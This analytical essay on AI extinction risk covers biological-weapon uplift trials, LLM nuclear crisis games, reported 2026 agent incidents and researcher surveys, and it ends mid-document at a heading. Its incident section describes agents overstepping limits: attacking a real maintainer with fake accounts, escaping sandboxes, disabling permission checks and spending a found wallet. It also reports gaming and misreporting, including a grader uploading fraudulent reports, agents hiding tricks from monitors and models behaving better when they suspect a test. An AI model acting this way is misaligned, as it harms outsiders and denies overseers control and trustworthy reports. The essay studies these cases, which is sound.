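A lone attacker usually lacks knowledge, materials and practice. Of these, AI can most easily supply knowledge, so it might help lone attackers the most. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. These measures mostly can't stop a state programme, so other countries have to deter it.

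The terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried and failed to make biological weapons, and later turned to nerve agents. A group like that might gain more from a good AI adviser than a lone attacker would, because it already has much of what an AI can't provide. Very few groups have had both Aum's resources and its aims.

States have their own experts, so an LLM would add least to what they know, but they can use any help on a scale that no terrorist could match. Hendrycks and colleagues report that 15 countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes during the twentieth century, but still consider terrorists and disturbed individuals the bigger danger. That may be right for biological weapons, since a government that released a contagious disease would risk killing its own people, but it is much less convincing for war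 in general.

### How an uplift experiment works

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. Members of one can use an AI model as well as the internet, while members of the other have only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The simplest measure of uplift is:

Uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

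An uplift of 3 could mean that the success rate rises from 20% to 60%, or from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. If 1,000 people a year made attempts at the lower rates, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.03 a year. The ratio therefore means little without the starting rate and the number of people trying. AI might also lead more people to try by making the task look easier than it is, which an experiment with volunteers can't measure.

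The measured benefit of an LLM depends heavily on the task chosen. LLMs produce text, so they can help most when the outcome is a written plan. Laboratory work also requires steady hands, the ability to notice when something looks wrong, and the patience to start again. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) started from the premise that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. The participants in this pilot study were Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done this kind of laboratory work.

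A study's results also depend on whether its participants are novices or experts. Novices have the most to learn from a model, but they may not notice when it is wrong or know what to ask next. Experts need less help, though they can spot a bad answer and use a good one. A study of novices is most relevant to lone attackers, and a study of experts to states and well-funded groups.

### From null results to stronger safeguards

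The earliest experiments found little evidence that LLMs help people plan biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had small teams write attack plans with or without an LLM, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

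By 2025, models were outscoring specialists on some tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues, covers practical laboratory problems. To score on a question, a test-taker has to identify every correct statement in a list, so random guessing on a list of five would succeed about 3% of the time. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions chosen to match their specialities. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%.

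Such a test measures the quality of advice when an expert writes the question. A novice might leave out an important detail or misunderstand a correct answer.

Anthropic also ran a trial with people, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the group without it. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, which included Google DeepMind and Meta.

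Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education make one. The trial had so few people in each group that one or two unusually able members could have moved the average a good deal, so it supports caution better than it supports an estimate of how much the model helped.

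*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the true figure was probably between 2.6 and 6.9. Novices with LLMs also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may have favoured the novices.

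The LLMs often did better alone than the novices did with their help, evidently because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one of a kind used in gene therapy. They received training only in safety and how to use LLMs. Seventy-seven had the best models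 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks.

| | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when the team planned the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with LLMs and five without them succeeded. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If LLMs had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

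The participants with LLMs did better on other measures. Of those with LLMs, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain the gap. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold uplift, with a plausible range from about 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made participants do worse, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants with LLMs came to think less of them over the weeks, while those without became surer that LLMs would have helped.

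Lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task that people had to plan at the computer before doing anything by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with LLMs as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. The 12 who finished were 41% of that smaller group, so far fewer people had failed at the practical work than it first appeared.

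Many of the others had followed bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. If a current model had given all 60 people who requested materials a sound plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have had better manual skills.

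Some biosecurity specialists think practical skill was never much of an obstacle. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on a lack of skill to prevent misuse, arguing that the simplest kinds need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even though other people had stocked and paid for the laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, then produce something far more dangerous than a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

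### The newest models

Anthropic uses two levels to rate the danger. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher level if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make new ones. The higher level is more relevant to extinction, since no known disease comes close to killing everyone.

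In the company's test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus that other scientists had already described. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who had used Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview made 4.0 when it worked alone.

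This was a real improvement, but a procedure with two fatal mistakes fails just as surely as one with seven. Nobody produced a complete one, and the best still had two. An expert could probably find and repair two mistakes much more easily than seven, though, so the same improvement could matter more to a state laboratory than to a novice. (The results were noisy. People using Opus 4.5, an older model, had made fewer mistakes than those using Opus 4.6.)

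In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. The model tended to elaborate on people's bad ideas without challenging them, and to choose complicated methods over simple ones. More than a dozen specialists also tested it. Their median score for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. However, experts who worked with it could consistently produce largely feasible plans, which the company took as a sign that the model amplifies people's existing abilities.

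In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below the higher level, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the same rating and says that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the higher level. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly says that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help, but that people still had to supply judgement.

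These ratings depend on the opinions of very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, agreed that the model was probably below the higher level. But it noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the tests, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check. The reviewers also thought that one automated test gave human competitors two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

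The most recent protections divide users into two groups. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model under another name, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers can't delete the dangerous knowledge without losing some of the benefits, because information that helps an AI make a vaccine can also help make a weapon, as a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Chivers's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) points out. Vetting users doesn't remove the risk either, because someone with a legitimate laboratory job may be the person best able to misuse the model.

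On this evidence, current LLMs probably help competent biologists work faster and give novices better information. They don't yet seem able to supply the new ideas and sound judgement needed to create a disease worse than any in history. The uncertainty is much greater than it was two years ago, and it is greater for well-resourced teams than for lone attackers.

### Language models with nuclear weapons

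States already have weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, so AI could increase the danger just by affecting how leaders use them. Researchers have studied this by having LLMs play national leaders in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and others found that several models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and others compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the LLMs significantly more aggressive.

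In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer experiment at King's College London. Three models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was accidental.

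At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the program turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full exchange. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

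GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it used them 17% of the time and lost every game it played against another model. In games that would end on a known turn, it used them every time and won 75%. A safety test with only open-ended games would have made the model look much more peaceful than it was.

The models' choices in these games are weak evidence of what they would choose in a war, because nobody died and the models could lose only the game. In some of the instructions, Payne told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again and that it had to press its advantage, so he was partly measuring whether the models followed instructions. Making concessions also meant giving up on winning. No humans played the same games for comparison, and all three models are now old. Payne's rules determined how often accidents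 happened, so their frequency is not evidence of how common such accidents would be in a real crisis.

The games show that LLMs can reason fluently about nuclear war without sharing the view, held by leaders since 1945, that the first use of a nuclear weapon is unthinkable. Payne points out that nobody is proposing to let LLMs make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries are exploring AI for analysis and advice. An AI adviser that presents a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary option could influence a frightened leader with an hour to decide.

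### Few attackers want extinction

The argument for weaponisation is weakest where it moves from mass death to extinction. Terrorists usually want concessions, revenge or converts, and states want to win, all of which require survivors. Even Aum Shinrikyo meant to spare its own members. A disease or a war could kill most of humanity and still leave far more than the few thousand people who might be enough to rebuild the population.

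This can reverse the ranking of the two dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted attack that kills millions has a 10% chance of happening, and that one in 1,000 such attacks leads to extinction. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 1% chance of happening, and that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Redwood Research guessed. Weaponisation is then ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but it has only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, compared with 0.25% for a takeover. Someone could therefore accept everything Franzen writes about the greater danger from people and still think that AI itself is more likely to cause human extinction.

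One reply is that attackers don't fully control what they release. Someone who released a contagious disease to kill one city's population might kill a billion people. But to cause extinction, the disease would still have to reach every isolated community, which would be hard even for an attacker who was trying to do that.

Arms races and accidents can lead to disaster without anyone wanting it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. American warships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface, and the crew, out of radio contact, didn't know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Automated forces might act too quickly for anyone to intervene in this way.

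In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks war above terrorism and totalitarianism as a threat to humanity's future. He says AI could make war worse by speeding up the invention of weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, by convincing governments that whoever falls behind will lose everything, and by miscalculating when it controls military systems. He rates such a catastrophe as moderately plausible and highly severe, though he acknowledges that these ratings come from his own intuition. But war does have a longer record than terrorism of turning new technologies into means of mass killing.

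An arms race or an accident could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted, but that doesn't explain how the last survivors would die. RAND's team found extinction implausible unless someone intended it, and a nuclear war fought with existing arsenals would almost certainly leave survivors. For war to cause extinction, countries would probably have to build weapons that nobody could survive.

A government might build a weapon that could kill everyone in the hope that it would deter attacks and never be used. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn discussed such a "doomsday machine", which would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He rejected the idea, partly because the machine might go off by mistake. AI could make such a weapon cheaper to design, and a government that feared a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to use it. If that machine mistook a false alarm for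 an attack and nobody could stop it, the extinction would result from both weaponisation and loss of control.

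## Harmful conduct by models in tests and in use

A government that let an AI control a weapon would rely on it to stay within its instructions. In 2026, models from several companies went well outside theirs, usually while trying to finish an ordinary task. Some observers see this behavior as the beginnings of what Baum called dangerous goals, while others attribute it to over-persistence, imitation of human writing, or mistakes.

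### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it did for all such tests at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

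In the worst run, the model proposed a change containing malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the test.

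If the attack was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would do harm.

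After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked anyway, in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's mistakes also all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The team listed 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all in favor of the maintainer being simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

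They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
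| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations would presumably go further. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

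Mythos 5 used fake identities and manipulation without anyone suggesting them, and a takeover would need both. But nothing in the investigation suggests that it had any goal beyond getting the data it had been sent to fetch. Simple error is a better explanation for why the attack began than for why the model continued after the corrections.

### Weakened sandboxes

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, which blocks access to data and networks the agents aren't meant to use. Anthropic now tests what its models do when the sandbox is deliberately weakened. In these tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

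They appear to come from Siren, a test that O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misuse what they find far less often than earlier ones did.

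Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report a hole in the sandbox, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. This fits over-persistence better than a wish to escape. A model that wanted to escape for its own ends would have little reason to stop when told the rules, unless it was hiding that wish.

### Behaving well during a test

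A model might also behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. In its work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves 39% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.6% of them (0.04 × 0.39). It would look safer than Mythos 5.2, even though it was as bad as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect a test. The 39% and the 96% come from different tests, so this example doesn't estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves. It shows that a model can rarely misbehave in tests and still misbehave often when it doesn't suspect one.

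A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's attempt to find out whether noticing affects behavior. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

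The same uncertainty applies to AISI's table of attacks on outsiders. Mythos 5, which attacked most, considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made its models behave better or just made them better at recognising the test.

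Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its victims are imaginary may do things it would refuse to do to real people. But Mythos 5 wrote, and may have believed, that a real person was imaginary. The AISI team therefore recommends treating bad conduct in a simulation as serious evidence, even when the model has written that it is in one.

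When Anthropic monitored real use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always in aid of the user's task. The company found no long-running deception. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the rate could still be close to 100 cases per million completions, and the monitor may have failed to recognise others.

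### Threatening sentences

Some researchers have looked for danger in what models write rather than in what they do. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExistBench, a set of 2,138 story openings in which an AI assistant is in conflict with humanity. In one, the assistant discovers that people deliberately limited its abilities, becomes furious and is about to list what it will do next.

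Researchers tested ten models using prefix completion, a feature of some AI services that makes a model continue a supplied opening as though it had begun its own answer that way. They scored the completions from 0 to 100 for hostility and for practical danger. Even when instructed to act as a faithful assistant, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 66 for hostility and 40 for danger on the English openings. The same models never averaged more than 10 on a standard set of harmful requests. When offered equal numbers of tools for protecting and destroying humans, models often chose the destructive ones.

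Cui and colleagues infer that LLMs tend to retaliate when people act against them. But the team and its helper models had written the grievance, the anger and the promise of action, and the tested model only continued the text. A model that predicts text well would not follow such an opening with a cheerful offer to help. It could write the threats without planning to harm anyone, as a novelist does when writing a murderer's lines. The team's own analysis found that the threatening words depended strongly on the hostile words in the opening, as they would if the model were imitating a kind of story.

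The study also doesn't measure whether a model could carry out an attack. It assumes that the model has access to whatever dangerous tools it chooses, but text announcing a nuclear strike doesn't cause one. Such text would matter more if the model were running as an agent that controlled real equipment, because an attacker who could insert the opening lines could then turn the agent against its owners. That is a real security weakness, but it is evidence about what people could make an LLM do rather than what it would do if left alone.

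### OpenAI's 19 cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Several happened while the company was training or testing a model.

In one case, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was "ethical", but it carried on. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. It reasoned that anyone could have stolen the funds and that they were "effectively abandoned". Like Mythos 5, which decided that its victim was imaginary, this model raised the right objection but dismissed it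 for a poor reason.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which held aggregate figures on health spending, and reached both public and non-public files. Coker dates the breach to June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, so the date is uncertain. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, believed that the agent had seen no personal information, but he objected to how long OpenAI had taken to reveal the breach. Spending statistics can help an agent answer a question but are almost useless for gaining power, so over-persistence seems a likelier explanation than power-seeking.

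The most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, involved a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models. According to Forlini, the model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. If a grader can't be trusted, a company may reward the conduct it means to discourage.

Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. This behavior is hard to call an error because it involved many agents, lasted for weeks and continued after people tried to stop it.

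Yoshua Bengio's explanation of another incident may also fit the wiki. In July, OpenAI models that were taking hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio argues that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating during earlier training, because a grader that doesn't notice the cheating "pays out anyway". Agents with that training would have reason to share tricks and keep them from monitors without wanting anything more than a good score. (This is the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.)

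ÓhÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in showed no sign of a model pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. The blogger thezvi is much more concerned about OpenAI's models, and sees getting around restrictions to finish an assigned task as an early form of instrumental convergence and "the most classic alignment failure of all".

These two judgements are compatible. Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI to hate people or have a secret plan, and several of these agents did treat people's objections as obstacles to a goal. It is therefore less reassuring than it sounds that an agent was only trying to finish its task. These cases differ from a takeover because the tasks were small and came to an end. An agent that needs only one file has no reason to seek wider control after getting it.

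### People who misused AI

The clearest cases of people using AI to do harm involve hacking. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped choose what to steal and wrote the threats.

In November 2025 the company described a larger campaign. A group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and broken into a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Claude made mistakes that slowed them down, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

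Claude either believed a false story or complied with a request it should have refused, so its part in this can be explained without a hidden aim. But the AISI results make such misuse look harder to prevent. If a model readily finds reasons to think its victims aren't real or have agreed to the attack, a human attacker doesn't need to supply them.

Documented attempts to use AI in making weapons have been crude. Police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. American investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had also consulted an AI chat program. Only the attacker died in each case. People built similar bombs long before chatbots existed, so AI may have made little difference. Two attacks can't be used to measure how much AI helps in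 the way a controlled trial can.

All of these cases date from 2025 and involved much weaker models than the ones that later beat AISI's Zero Energy network, so they are a poor guide to what a determined group could do now.

### Counting incidents

A list of 19 incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave unless the number of runs is also known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusual in that it tries to supply that number. It describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude got into other people's systems. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. In each, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration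 mistake had connected it to the internet. Human error contributed much more to these incidents than to the later stages of Mythos 5's attack.

The rate depends enormously on which transcripts one counts.

| What one counts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Anthropic's wide search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's first search, where Claude might have reached the internet | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
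| Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking exercise | 9 in 43 | About 1 in 5 |

Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, so the first rate is weak evidence of its restraint. The last rate comes from a difficult exercise with the safeguards off, so we can't infer much from it about ordinary use. OpenAI makes the same point about incidents in which its models reached the internet during external tests.

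The public also hears mainly about incidents that companies find and choose to publish. Outside researchers reported the wiki episode in September, before OpenAI had disclosed it (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI then conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first disclosures that followed. A company that publishes 19 cases looks worse than one that publishes none, though it may only have searched harder or been more honest. People who misuse a model on their own computers may leave no record with any developer.

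Developers also miss some of this conduct. OpenAI discovered most of its cases months late. When AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, it warned that the results were lower limits on the amount of cheating. Motivated reasoning makes detection harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning finds a plausible excuse for the conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep detailed records, including an agent's written reasoning and tool use, and make them available to investigators on request.

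None of the harm in these records comes close to extinction. The agents that acted without permission took data, spent other people's money and wasted people's time. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found nothing worse than its four incidents, but worse events could still be too rare to have appeared. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that upper limit is about one in 160 million, or about six events a day for a service handling a billion conversations daily. The estimate also depends on the search being able to recognise a worse event, and it applies to the next model only if that model behaves like the ones already tested.

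## Surveys and forecasts of extinction

Most extinction warnings are about systems much more capable than existing models, whose record provides little evidence about them. Nobody can test those systems yet, so researchers have used surveys and forecasting tournaments to collect informed people's opinions about them.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

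The survey's median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, for example, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. Both figures are fair summaries of the survey, but neither describes a view that most researchers share.

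In another question, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outdo people at every task would more likely be good than bad for humanity, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The team paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. It found no sign that the people who declined would have changed the results much. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. The first group may have understood the danger better, or thought about it more because it already worried them.

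A less carefully chosen sample can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. People who attend an evening event about AI are probably more worried than most, but the slight difference in the question and more than two years of AI progress since the earlier survey may also have affected the result.

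### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What AI might do | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

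Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the overall estimate. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier for respondents to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

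The format of the answer also affects estimates. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The effect on AI researchers is probably much smaller because they are more used to numbers, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

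All three versions in the table also combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of them measures how likely researchers think extinction is. Estimates for the combined outcome can be much higher than estimates for extinction alone. In April 2023, Paul Christiano gave nearly a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that most people would die in that time, which includes cases with many survivors.

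### Superforecasters and experts

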